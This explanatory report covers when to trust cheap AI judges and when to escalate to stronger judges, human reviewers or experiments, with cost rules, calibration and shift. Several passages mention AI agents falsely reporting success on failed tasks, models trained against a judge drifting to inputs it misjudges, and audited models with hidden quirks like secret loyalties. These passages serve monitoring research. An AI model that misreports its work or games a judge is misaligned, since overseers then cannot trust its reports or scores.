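# When a Cheap Judge Is Unreliable: Routing Uncertain Inputs to Costly Actions

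## What is the choice between a cheap judge and a costly action?

A *cheap judge* is a fast, inexpensive evaluator used in place of a better but more expensive one. The *costly action* is what a system can do instead of relying on the cheap judge's verdict, such as asking a stronger judge, calling in a human reviewer, running the real experiment, or taking a precaution like holding back an output. A *router* is the rule that decides, for each input, whether to accept the cheap judge's verdict or take the costly action. Systems use routers because the cheap judge is wrong too often to be relied on alone and the costly action is too slow or expensive to take every time.

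Work on this problem goes back at least to C. K. Chow's 1970 analysis of when a classifier should decline to answer. It is now studied under several names, including selective classification, learning to defer and model cascades. Language models have made the problem common because one judge can cost far more than another. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested JEV, a hosted model that returns a verdict with probabilities but no written explanation. JEV cost $0.044 per 1,000 judgments, while GPT-6, the strong judge in the comparison, cost $12.18, about 277 times as much.

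### Three settings

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training language models, needs a score for the answers the model produces. A reward model, which is a network that learns from people's preferences between answers, supplies this score quickly. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) cites a leading reward model that picked the better answer only 46.6% of the time on the hard part of RM-Bench, a test with subtle content changes and misleading style. Random guessing would get 50%. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, got 78.9%, but it writes a long chain of reasoning for each comparison, which is too slow for every pair in a training run.

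The second setting is screening before human review. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Anoki generates short video ads from product catalogues and uses AI judges to flag suspected defects for human reviewers, whose time costs about $1.40 per ad. Reviewers still answer every question about every ad because the judges can miss defects. If reviewers had skipped the script question whenever its judge found nothing, they would have skipped it in 60 of the 88 reviews that found a script problem.

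In chemistry and materials science, the cheap judge is a predictive model and the costly action is a laboratory experiment or a long simulation. Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, describe a campaign in which a model ranked millions of candidate crystals by predicted stability, and an automated laboratory guided by those rankings reported dozens of new compounds within weeks. Independent experts reviewed the evidence and concluded that most of these compounds were misidentified or already known.

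### The vocabulary of error

To *escalate* is to take the costly action after consulting the cheap judge. To *bypass* is to take it regardless of the cheap judge's verdict, or without calling the judge. The *escalation rate* is the share of all inputs that receive the costly action.

A judge can *miss* a bad item by accepting it, or raise a *false alarm* by flagging a good one. *Sensitivity* is the share of bad items it flags, and *specificity* is the share of good items it passes. A judge can score high on one and low on the other. In *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026), 12 language models reviewed code for digital circuits before the expensive step of simulation. The test set had 114 designs, each in a correct and a buggy version. Eleven of the models missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, a sensitivity of at least 0.965, but their specificity ranged from 0.98 down to 0.41, so the worst of them rejected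 more than half of the correct designs.

A deployed ordering assistant for food and drink brands had the opposite fault. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, compared its automated quality gate with exhaustive human reading of the transcripts. The gate caught 2 of 9 recurring problems in one batch, and in another it flagged nothing while people confirmed 23 defects. (The AI judge behind it had often described the fault in its notes. The gate simply took no input from the judge's scores, so the sensitivity that mattered was that of the whole arrangement.)

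*Confidence* is the probability a judge assigns to its own verdict, and *calibration* is how closely that confidence matches how often the judge is right. When a calibrated judge gives verdicts at 0.9 confidence, nine in ten are correct. Li and colleagues found that JEV was poorly calibrated when asked to spot hallucinations in general prose without any reference text. Its average confidence was 0.91, but it agreed with the human labels 53.5% of the time. Even a well-calibrated judge may not be useful. If one output in ten is bad, a judge that passes every output at 0.9 confidence is perfectly calibrated but catches none of the bad ones.

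All these quantities are averages over some population of inputs. They may not hold for an *out-of-distribution input*, which is one unlike the data on which developers trained or calibrated the judge. The difference from that data can be subtle. On 42 designs that Mahmud tested with two kinds of bug, the models missed a total of 9 of 504 artificially injected faults and 28 of 504 real ones, which other language models had produced while writing code. A team that tested its reviewer only on injected faults would expect it to miss 1.8% of bugs, but it would miss 5.6% of the real ones.

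### A worked example

Suppose that out of 1,000 outputs, 100 are bad and 900 are good. A review costs 1 unit and always catches a bad output, while accepting a bad output costs 20 units. The judge is free, and its sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9. Three simple policies compare as follows.

| Policy | Reviews | Bad outputs accepted | Loss from bad outputs | Cost of reviews | Cost per output |
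|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0 | 100 | 2,000 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Review everything | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1.00 |
| Review what the judge flags | 180 | 10 | 200 | 180 | 0.38 |

In the last row, the judge correctly flags 90 of the 100 bad outputs and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 good ones. *Jev-LiteMAS* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form for a system in which a cheap model screens the work of AI agents. If π is the share of bad items, r is the sensitivity and f is the false-alarm rate (one minus specificity), then the escalation rate is πr + (1 − π)f, and the share of all items that are bad but not flagged is π(1 − r). With the numbers above, these are 0.18 and 0.01, so the cost per output is 0.18 × 1 + 0.01 × 20 = 0.38.

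Accuracy would have been a poor guide to this result. The judge is correct on 90% of outputs. Accepting every output is also correct 90% of the time, because 90% of outputs are good, but it costs five times as much as using the judge.

Half of what the judge flags is fine, which is normal when bad items are rare, but someone who saw only the review queue might also think the judge is poor. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) describes a small classifier that looks for AI agents reporting success on tasks they had failed. When it flagged a tenth of all runs, it found 72% of these false successes, and half of its flags were false alarms. The strongest language-model judge in the same comparison was thousands of times slower and found only 13%, so a costly action has to be shown to be better than the cheap judge. The share of bad items has to be measured on real traffic because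 it affects how often a flag is right. On a test set that was half bad, the judge in the example would be right on 90% of its flags instead of 50%.

Treating the judge as free makes little difference when a judgment costs far less than a review. If a review cost 277 times as much as a judgment, which was the cost ratio of GPT-6 to JEV, the judge's fee would raise the total from 0.380 to 0.384. For more expensive judges, the highest fee worth paying depends on which costs are counted. Wang and colleagues note that screening saves on review costs as long as the judge's fee is below the cost of the reviews it avoids, which here is 0.82 per output. If the cost of the ten misses is also included, the limit drops to 0.62, the difference between 0.38 and the cost of reviewing everything.

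### Two sources of loss

The table separates losses from trusting the cheap judge from losses due to the costly action. In the example, the first kind consists of misses, at 0.20 per output, and the second consists only of reviews, at 0.18. Accepting everything puts the whole loss in the first column, and reviewing everything puts it in the second. Even a perfect judge would leave a loss of 0.10, because somebody still has to review the 100 bad outputs.

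In real systems, the costly action can also produce errors. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, studied a model that predicts which days the Columbia River will be too warm for salmon. They set penalties of 100 for a missed warm day, 3 for a false alarm and 1 for an expert review. They counted errors in the final decision whether the model or the expert made it, so an expert who wrongly clears a warm day adds 100 to the total. Human verdicts can also be unreliable. One of Anoki's reviewers marked the product wrong in 57% of scenes with the judges' findings on screen, but in only 19% of the same scenes two weeks later with the findings hidden, so at least one of those passes contained many wrong verdicts.

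Reducing one kind of loss tends to raise the other. Most judges compute a score, and the system flags whatever falls on the wrong side of a threshold. The scores of good and bad outputs overlap, so a threshold that catches more of the bad outputs also flags more good ones, which then need review. Agarwaal and colleagues faced this choice with the judge that checks the product's appearance. At a cautious setting, 71% of its flags were correct, but it caught only 15 of 29 defective scenes. They chose a setting that catches nearly all defects but is wrong on about half of its flags, reasoning that a missed defect can reach customers, while a false flag takes a reviewer one click.

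Sending too many days to the expert can cost more than using no expert. One rule that Yu and colleagues tried sent 74.8% of days to the expert and covered 93.2% of the model's errors, the best coverage of any rule in the comparison, but it cost 1.244 per day. A fully automatic policy, with a threshold adjusted for the unequal costs, cost 0.596.

Which judge is better can depend on the same costs. In Mahmud's test, Gemini 3.8 Flash missed no bugs and rejected 13.2% of correct modules, while Claude Haiku 5.5 missed 3.5% and rejected 1.8%. At those rates, Gemini would cost 0.22 per output in the worked example and Haiku 0.18, but Gemini would cost less than Haiku if a miss cost more than about 30. GPT-4.1, which missed 1.8% and rejected 58.8%, would cost 0.66, including 0.53 for reviewing correct outputs. Its real cost may be higher because, as Mahmud points out, engineers who receive too many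 false alarms start to ignore the warnings, and they then miss real bugs.

A better judge can improve on both counts at once. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 70% to 86% when Mahmud had it trace the circuit's logic before giving its verdict, mostly because it rejected correct code less often. For any fixed judge, though, the costs determine the best threshold.

### Single decisions and averages

A router must decide what to do with each individual output. Much of the statistical work on AI judges instead estimates an average, such as the share of a model's answers that are correct. The two tasks are easy to confuse because they use the same error rates.

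In the worked example, the judge flags 18% of outputs when only 10% are bad. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that an imperfect judge generally biases the raw average, and they apply a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. They count correct answers as positives, while this report counts bad outputs as positives, so sensitivity and specificity swap. In this report's terms, the true share of bad outputs is (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1). For the example, that gives (0.18 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.08 / 0.8 = 0.10, which matches the true share. The correction doesn't identify which ten of the 820 outputs the judge passed are bad.

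Other methods get the average without estimating sensitivity and specificity. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes one, prediction-powered inference, which takes the judge's average over all items and subtracts the average gap between judge and human on a small sample that people have also labelled. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) also treats human ratings as the quantity of interest and the model's ratings as cheap auxiliary data, and calculates how many of each a study needs.

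These methods need human labels on a carefully designed sample, whereas a router sends people the outputs that seem likely to be bad. A system that reviews only flagged outputs therefore collects plenty of evidence about its false alarms but none about its misses. To measure its misses, people have to review outputs that the judge passed. This is slow, since 100 such reviews in the worked example would find about one bad output.

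The correction fails for a judge that never flags anything. Its sensitivity is zero and its specificity is one, so the formula divides zero by zero. Zhang and colleagues had this problem with the ordering assistant. The gate counted zero failures, which was compatible with any number of real ones, so only the people reading transcripts could supply a figure.

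## What is the best escalation rule when the error rates are known?

The worked example compared three fixed policies for a whole batch of outputs. Given the probability that the cheap judge is wrong about a particular output, a router can calculate which action is cheaper for that output.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a verdict has probability e of being wrong, an error costs C, and the costly action costs k and always gives the right answer. Accepting the verdict then costs eC on average, and escalating costs k. The router should escalate when eC > k, or equivalently when e > k/C. This is Chow's rule, from C. K. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). The rule is optimal because the total cost is a sum over outputs, so choosing the action with the lower expected cost for each one minimizes the expected total.

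In the worked example, a missed bad output costs 20 and a review costs 1, so the router should escalate when the chance that an output is bad exceeds 1/20, or 5%. The judge passes 820 outputs, and 10 of them are bad. An output with a "good" verdict therefore has a 10/820, or about 1.2%, chance of being bad, provided it resembles those on which the error rates were measured. Accepting it costs 0.24 on average, less than a review, so the router accepts it. After a "bad" verdict, the output is bad half the time. Accepting it would cost 10 on average, so the router escalates.

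The judge's fee has no effect on this threshold. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) gives a more general threshold, which divides the extra cost of rejecting an input by the extra cost of an error, both measured relative to the cost of a correct verdict. The fee has already been paid when the router decides, so it adds the same amount to all three costs and cancels out. The threshold does depend on the cost of a miss. If that cost were above 82, even a 1.2% risk would be too high, and the cheapest policy would be to review everything.

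The 1.2% is an average over all the outputs the judge passed. Many judges also return a score, and the router can do better by using it. Suppose the scores divide the same 1,000 outputs into four groups.

| Verdict | Chance of being bad | Outputs | Bad outputs | Saving per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 90% | 60 | 54 | 17.0 |
| Bad | 30% | 120 | 36 | 5.0 |
| Good | 8% | 100 | 8 | 0.6 |
| Good | 0.3% | 720 | 2 | −0.9 |

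The last column is the expected loss from accepting an output minus the cost of reviewing it. Chow's rule escalates the first three groups, including 100 outputs that the judge passed. That takes 280 reviews, leaves two misses, and lowers the cost per output from 0.38 to 0.32.

Chow also showed how to calculate the error rate from the escalation rate. If lowering the threshold past 8% makes the router escalate 100 more outputs, each with an 8% chance of being bad, the number of misses should fall by 8. This calculation requires no labels, but the probabilities have to be right.

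*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors. For example, if the judge's score put the third group's risk at 4% instead of 8%, the router would accept those outputs and the cost would return to 0.38.

### Unequal costs

Suppose the system can discard a flagged output as well as accept or review it, and that discarding a good one wastes 3 units. Half of the flagged outputs are good, so discarding one wastes 1.5 units on average. A review uses only 1 unit, so it is still the better choice. If discarding a good output wasted only 1.5 units, the average would fall to 0.75. The system should then discard everything the judge flags and review nothing, for a total of 0.335 units per output.

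The two verdicts need different thresholds because a wrong "good" is a miss and a wrong "bad" is a false alarm. With costs of 20 for a miss and 3 for a false alarm, the thresholds are 1/20 and 1/3. In *Optimal Model Activation Policies for Inference Networks of Large Language Models*, Charalampakos, Alam and colleagues (2026) find that when a cheap language model is backed by an expensive one, the optimal policy for classification tasks also has a separate confidence threshold for each class the cheap model can predict.

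In the salmon study, a miss counts as much as 100 expert reviews and a false alarm as much as 3. Assuming the expert is always right, Yu and colleagues send a day to the expert if the probability that the model is wrong exceeds 0.01 for a day it calls safe, or 0.333 for a day it calls warm. A "safe" day with a 2% chance of being warm goes to the expert because accepting the model's call has an expected loss of 2 reviews, more than the one review needed to check it. A "warm" day with a 30% chance of being safe doesn't, because the expected loss is only 0.9 reviews. The model therefore decides alone when the probability that a day is warm is below 1% or above 67%, and the expert decides the rest.

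Review also stops being worthwhile above a certain cost. If both errors carry the same penalty, the worst case is an input for which either verdict is equally likely to be wrong. The expected loss is then half the penalty, so a review that costs more than that is never worthwhile. With penalties of 100 and 3, the limit is only about 2.9, because the system can call any doubtful day warm and risk only the smaller penalty.

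Very low thresholds are hard to use. Yu and colleagues trained a separate model to estimate the risk of error from six groups of signals, using 1,195 days on which the original model had made about 98 errors. The new estimates ranked errors slightly better than the original model's confidence did. But using them also required separating risks just below 1% from risks just above it, with very few errors to learn from. The resulting policy reviewed 44% of days and cost 0.567 per day, while Chow's rule applied to the original confidence reviewed 31% and cost 0.416.

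### A budget works like a price

Many teams have a limit on reviews but no obvious price for each one. Suppose reviewers can handle only 100 of the 1,000 outputs in the table. They do best by reviewing all 60 outputs in the riskiest group and 40 of the 120 in the next-riskiest group.

A higher price would have led to the same choice. If a review cost 6 instead of 1, outputs with a 30% risk would break even, since 0.3 × 20 = 6. The router would escalate riskier outputs, accept safer ones, and could escalate a random third of the break-even outputs to use up the budget. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) uses this equivalence to turn a cap on the escalation rate into a price per escalation. According to *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019), Chow solved both versions of the problem in 1957.

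A third way to state the problem is to set a target error rate for accepted outputs and accept as many as possible within it. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, prove that the same kind of rule is optimal whether the problem sets a fixed penalty for each rejection, a target error rate or a minimum share of accepted outputs. The rule accepts outputs whose risk is below a threshold, rejects those above it and chooses at random for those exactly at it.

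The threshold is usually not equal to the target, though. Suppose at most 1% of accepted outputs may be bad. The router can still accept some outputs with a risk above 1%, because the safest group is well under the target. If it accepts 74 of the 100 outputs in the 8% group, the accepted set will have about 8 bad outputs in 794, just under 1%.

When the budget limits the number of escalations, the best rule is to escalate the outputs with the largest expected savings. Yu and colleagues prove this by showing that each escalation changes the total cost by its own saving, whatever else the router escalates, so the best set of k escalations is the k with the largest savings. Extra budget therefore has diminishing returns. In the table, the first 60 reviews save 17 units each, the next 120 save 5 each, and the next 100 save 0.6 each, while any further reviews would increase the total cost.

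Ranking outputs by expected saving gives the same order as ranking them by risk of error if all errors are equally harmful, but the order can reverse if they are not. In the salmon study, a "safe" day with a 5% risk of error has an expected saving of 4, while a "warm" day with a 40% risk has an expected saving of only 0.2. A router that sent the least certain days first would wrongly spend its budget on these warm days before the safe ones.

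The same reasoning applies to a chain of several models. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) shows that, at the optimum, the ratio of expected accuracy gained to expected money spent is the same at every threshold. If one threshold yielded three extra correct answers per dollar and another yielded one, moving some of the spending to the first would improve accuracy at no extra cost.

The downside of escalating can also change from one moment to the next. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies experts who work through a queue, where that downside includes the delay to later cases.

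### When the second evaluator can also be wrong

Chow's rule assumes that the costly action always gives the right answer. A stronger AI judge can also be wrong, so the router has to compare it with the cheap judge. Jitkrittum and colleagues derive the best rule for this case. They count every error as equally bad and measure the cost of escalating, c, as a fraction of the cost of an error. In the worked example, c would be 0.05.

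For a given input, let a₁ be the probability that the first evaluator is right and a₂ the probability that the second is. Accepting the first verdict has an expected cost of 1 − a₁. Escalating has an expected cost of (1 − a₂) + c. Escalating is cheaper when

a₂ − a₁ > c.

This is the *Bayes-optimal* rule, meaning no other rule has a lower expected cost when the probabilities are known. If the second evaluator is always right, a₂ is 1 and the condition becomes 1 − a₁ > c, which is Chow's rule.

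The new rule can reverse which of two inputs should be escalated. Suppose the first judge has a 55% chance of being right about one input and the second judge has a 58% chance. The gain of 0.03 is less than the 0.05 needed to escalate, so the router should accept the first judge's verdict, even though it is little better than a coin flip. On another input, the chances are 90% and 99%. The gain is 0.09, so the router should escalate even though the first judge is probably right.

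Jitkrittum and colleagues also calculate the loss from a wrong routing decision, which is the distance between a₂ − a₁ and c. Escalating the first of those inputs would lose only 0.02 of an error. Slightly inaccurate estimates therefore do little harm, because they can change the decision only when a₂ − a₁ is close to c, and the loss is then small.

When the second model is fallible, escalating more inputs can increase errors. Charalampakos and colleagues show that this happens once the threshold reaches inputs on which the first model is more accurate than the second. Suppose the first model's confidence is perfectly calibrated and spread evenly between 50% and 100%, and the second model is right 90% of the time regardless of the first model's confidence. With no escalation, the error rate is 25%. Escalating everything below 90% confidence, which is 80% of inputs, lowers it to 9%. Escalating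 the remaining 20% as well raises it to 10%. A system with a target of 10% could reach it by escalating only 60% of inputs, and escalating the other 40% too would leave the error rate at 10%.

The second evaluator can be useful even if it is worse on average, because the rule compares the two on each input. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes a chain in which the most accurate judge went first and passed its least confident verdicts to weaker judges. For three types of hallucination, accuracy was highest when the first judge escalated 20–30% of items, and eventually fell at higher rates. For another type, every escalation rate tested lowered accuracy.

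Sometimes no escalation rule can improve accuracy much. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) sent a small model's least confident answers to Gemma 4 31B, a larger model that was less accurate on the task (87.5% against the small model's 92.7%). The larger model was right on so few of the prompts the small one got wrong that no rule could have helped much. For another version of the small model, deferring a tenth of its answers lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 92.9%.

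### When the first judge's confidence is enough

The Bayes-optimal rule is hard to apply in practice because it depends on how likely the second evaluator is to be right about a given input, and the router has to decide before calling that evaluator. Most routers therefore use only the first judge's confidence and escalate when it is low.

Jitkrittum and colleagues show that a threshold on a₁ gives the best possible accuracy at every escalation rate if ranking inputs by a₁ puts them in the same order as ranking them by a₁ − a₂. This condition means that the less reliable the first judge is on an input, the more the second judge improves accuracy on that input.

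In the simplest case, the second evaluator has a constant error rate. Suppose it is right 95% of the time, and the first judge's chances of being right on three inputs are 60%, 80% and 92%. Escalating raises the chance of a correct verdict by 0.35, 0.15 and 0.03, so the gain is largest where the first judge is least reliable. If c is 0.05, the rule is to escalate whenever the first judge's chance of being right is below 90%.

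The gains can keep the same order even if the second judge's error rate varies. If its chances of being right on the same inputs were 85%, 92% and 96%, the gains would be 0.25, 0.12 and 0.04, which is still the same order. This may be why confidence works well for many ordinary pairs of models. Jitkrittum and colleagues trained a small and a larger image classifier on all the classes in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. A rule that used both models' confidence did little better than one that used only the smaller model's.

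The condition concerns only the order of the judge's confidence scores, so a badly calibrated judge can still meet it. If a judge reported 99%, 97% and 95% confidence on three inputs when its true chances of being right were 92%, 80% and 60%, a router with a fixed budget would still escalate the right inputs. A router with a fixed price per escalation and a threshold of 90% would escalate none of them, when it should escalate the last two.

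Bouchard measures how much is lost when the condition holds only partly. His formula uses AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. For two models with accuracies p₁ and p₂, let A₁ and A₂ be how well the first model's confidence predicts whether each of them is right. The average gain in accuracy over escalating the same number of inputs at random is

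p₁(1 − p₁)(A₁ − ½) − p₂(1 − p₂)(A₂ − ½).

Suppose the first model is right 70% of the time, the second is right 90% of the time, and A₁ is 0.8. If the first model's confidence doesn't predict the second's errors at all, A₂ is 0.5 and the gain is 6.3 percentage points. If it predicts the second's errors as well as it predicts the first's, A₂ is 0.8 and the gain falls to 3.6 points. In that case, the confidence partly measures how hard a question is for any model, and escalating a hard question doesn't help if the second model also gets it wrong.

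Bouchard tested this with simulated scores for eight language models. He held A₁ at 0.9 and made the scores depend increasingly on difficulty shared by the models. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the average gain from the first model's score fell from 3.9 points to −1.1, which is worse than escalating at random. A designer who checks only how well the confidence predicts the first judge's errors would not notice this drop.

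### Specialists and noisy labels

Jitkrittum and colleagues identify two ways in which confidence fails on familiar inputs, and a third when the inputs change. One of the first two occurs when the second judge is a specialist. Suppose half of all outputs are code and half are essays. The first judge is right about 70% of the code and 60% of the essays. The second, a code specialist, is right about 95% of the code but only 50% of the essays. With no escalation, overall accuracy is 65%. If the budget covers half the outputs, a router that uses confidence will send the essays, because the first judge is less confident about them, and accuracy will drop to 60%. Sending the code instead would raise it to 77.5%.

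In one experiment, the first model was a general image classifier, and the second was a larger model trained on every dog picture in ImageNet plus a varying share of the other pictures. When that share was 100%, escalating the inputs on which the first model had low confidence worked well. When it was 4% or 2%, this confidence rule sent the second model many non-dog pictures, which it had hardly been trained on. A rule that compared the confidence of both models did much better by sending mainly the dogs. This second rule is impractical for routing because it runs the second model on every input, but it shows how much accuracy the confidence rule was missing.

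The other failure comes from noise in the *reference label*, the expensive verdict that testers treat as the truth. If people's labels for some outputs are close to random, no judge can predict them, so a stronger judge will do no better than a weak one. A confidence rule escalates these outputs first, because the first judge is least likely to be right on them.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 outputs have random labels, so each judge matches the label half the time. On another 300, the first judge is right 70% of the time and the second 95%. The remaining 500 are easy for both. If only 200 outputs can be escalated, a rule that escalates the first judge's least confident verdicts would pick the 200 with random labels and gain nothing. Escalating 200 from the group of 300 instead would give 50 more correct verdicts.

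Jitkrittum and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, by giving random labels to the training images in 10 or 25 of the classes. The confidence rule kept sending images from those classes to a larger model that did equally badly on them. The result was similar on Mini-ImageNet with a noise rate of 60%.

In both situations a learned rule did better. The researchers took labelled examples that both models had answered and scored each example 1 if only the second model was right, −1 if only the first was, and 0 otherwise. They then trained a very small network to predict this score from the first model's output probabilities, and escalated when the prediction exceeded c. The network could learn, for instance, that the second model is good with dogs, or that extremely low confidence is a sign that both models will fail.

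The learned rule needs reference labels and verdicts from both models on the same inputs, which meant holding out 10,000 images from training in the ImageNet experiments. When the dog specialist had been trained on 8% of the non-dog images, its strengths were harder to predict, and the rule's network fitted its training examples much better than new ones. If the first model's output doesn't help predict where the second will fail, the best available prediction of the second model's accuracy is a constant, and the rule reduces to a confidence threshold.

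## Why does a cheap judge fail on unfamiliar inputs?

Chow's rule and its variants depend on the probability that a verdict is wrong. Developers estimate this probability from past inputs, so the estimate can be far off when new inputs differ from those. The resulting errors are often systematic because a learned judge relies on whatever features predicted the right verdict in its training data, and some of those features have little to do with quality.

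### Shortcuts in the training data

A reward model learns from pairs of answers in which someone has chosen the better one. It gives each answer a score, and the difference between the scores r₁ and r₂ determines the probability that the first answer is better:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂))).

Training adjusts the model to give a high probability to the answers people chose. The model can use any feature that helps predict those choices, including length. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier work in which the longer answer was chosen in 56–63% of pairs across public datasets, so always picking the longer answer would beat guessing. Reward models amplify this mild imbalance into a strong correlation between length and score.

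Longer answers often contain more useful information, so preferring them can improve a judge's accuracy on familiar inputs, but it does harm when the longer answer is worse. In an example from *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered its score by only 0.01, to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised its score by 0.19, to 4.66.

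Features other than length can also mislead a judge. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), adding an irrelevant prefix to some good and bad answers lowered a standard reward model's accuracy on familiar data by 11.4 percentage points. An adversary can also search for inputs that a judge gets wrong, and training a model to maximize the judge's score can lead the model to such inputs even if nobody intends it.

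### Below chance on RM-Bench

Liu and colleagues designed RM-Bench to separate style from substance. For most prompts, the same language model wrote a correct answer and a subtly wrong one. They produced each answer in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. Comparing every correct version with every wrong one gives nine pairs per prompt. The styles match in three pairs, the correct answer has the richer style in another three, and the wrong answer has the richer style in the three "hard" pairs.

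The leading reward model averaged 46.6% on the hard pairs across four subjects, but it scored only 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code. Scores this far below chance are a sign that the model relied on the wrong feature. Reversing all its verdicts on the hard mathematics pairs would have given 71.6%. Of the 20 best models overall, 13 scored below 50% on the hard pairs. However, Liu and colleagues built these pairs to be misleading, so the scores don't predict the error rate on ordinary inputs.

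Newer reward models can do much better. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a family of models trained on 26 million preference pairs, which human reviewers and language models helped select. Wang and colleagues instead kept an older dataset and weighted some pairs more than others. The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench, in per cent.

| Reward model | Correct answer has richer style | Same style | Wrong answer has richer style |
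|---|---|---|---|
| Leading model in 2024 | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork V2, 0.6 billion parameters | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 |
| Skywork V2, 8 billion parameters (Llama) | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |
| Wang and colleagues, original weights | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 |
| Wang and colleagues, new weights | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 |

The large Skywork model shows that a fast reward model can learn to rely less on style, but the smallest one, which would be the cheapest judge, is barely better than chance on the hard pairs. Changing the weights gained 14.2 points on the hard pairs but lost 14.0 where style and correctness agreed, because style had been useful evidence there. Wang and colleagues chose the weights using RM-Bench, so the gain could be smaller on other tests of style.

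Removing one shortcut can create another problem. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites two methods that weakened the link between length and score but more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer answer. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found a similar overcorrection in several newer reward models. When a language model made correct solutions to school mathematics problems wordier without changing their answers, the reward models scored them above wrong solutions less often.

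A reward model that does well on RM-Bench can still rely on other shortcuts. Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model could judge correctly and added a wrong answer suggested by the user. The five models they tested then favoured the user's answer in 24% to 63% of cases, and the large Skywork model in the table did so in 31%.

### A specialist judge on a new task

Few teams have millions of examples to train a judge on. In a small 2026 experiment, a developer trained Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to score signs of misaligned behaviour in other models. The first training examples came from a model trained to write insecure code. The developer then tested the judge on AuditBench, a set of language models that Anthropic researchers had given hidden quirks, such as secret loyalties or made-up citations. The judge's scores agreed with a stronger model's scores no better than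 chance. Adding 413 training examples from four of the quirks raised the correlation with the stronger model's scores to 0.48.

The developer next gave the judge to an AI agent that was trying to identify the quirks. Over 25 audits per quirk, the judge significantly improved the agent's success on one quirk from the training data. It significantly reduced success on another, which the agent had usually identified without help. The agent was also tested on two quirks absent from training. With the judge, it identified one of them in about one more audit out of 25 and the other in about four fewer. Differences of that size could easily be due to chance. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that the judge's training carried over to new quirks, but it was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

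### Three ways the inputs can change

Suppose the judge in the worked example checks an online shop's automated replies to customers. One reply in ten is bad, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9. Later changes could make these figures misleading in three ways.

The mix of inputs can change, which researchers call *covariate shift*. Suppose the judge catches 95% of the bad replies in English but only 45% of those in Spanish. If 90 of every 100 bad replies are in English, its sensitivity is 0.9. If the shop expands and half of the bad replies are in Spanish, sensitivity falls to 0.7. The judge then misses 30 bad replies out of 100 instead of 10, even though it is as good as before in each language. A detector that compares new inputs with old ones could pick up the larger share of Spanish replies. If the test data had contained no Spanish, the developers would have had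 no sensitivity figure for Spanish replies.

The share of bad items can change, which is known as *label shift*. Suppose a faulty update makes 40% of replies bad without changing what good or bad replies look like. The judge's sensitivity and specificity stay at 0.9, but it now passes 580 of every 1,000 replies, and 40 of those are bad. The risk in a passed reply has risen from 1.2% to 6.9%, above the 5% threshold, so the router should escalate everything. A detector that examines one reply at a time would find nothing unusual. Comparing whole batches could reveal the change, since the judge would flag 42% of replies instead of 18%. More false alarms on a new kind of input could produce the same rise, so people would have to label a sample to find the cause.

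The link between an input and its correct verdict can also change, which is called *concept shift*. Suppose the shop shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14. The correct verdict on a reply that promises 30 days changes from good to bad, even though the text is identical. No detector that uses only inputs can identify this change. The shop would have to give the judge the new policy or collect new reference labels.

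When a judge relies on a shortcut, the first and last of these can be hard to tell apart. In the hard pairs of RM-Bench, the facts that make an answer correct have not changed, so only the mix of inputs is different. But for a judge that relies on length, the link between length and quality has reversed, since longer answers used to be better and are now worse. A detector that checked only length would miss the problem because long and short answers are both familiar.

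### Why confidence fails as well

A reward model's confidence comes from the same scores as its verdict, so a shortcut affects both. Suppose that, in the score difference between two answers, content contributes 0.5 in favour of the correct answer and style contributes 2 in favour of the more polished one.

| Which answer is more polished? | Score difference | Verdict | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
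| The correct one | 2.5 | Right | 92% |
| Neither | 0.5 | Right | 62% |
| The wrong one | 1.5 | Wrong | 82% |

A router that escalates verdicts below 80% confidence would escalate the second pair, which the judge got right, and accept the wrong verdict on the third. The judge could still be well calibrated on its training data if polished answers were usually correct there.

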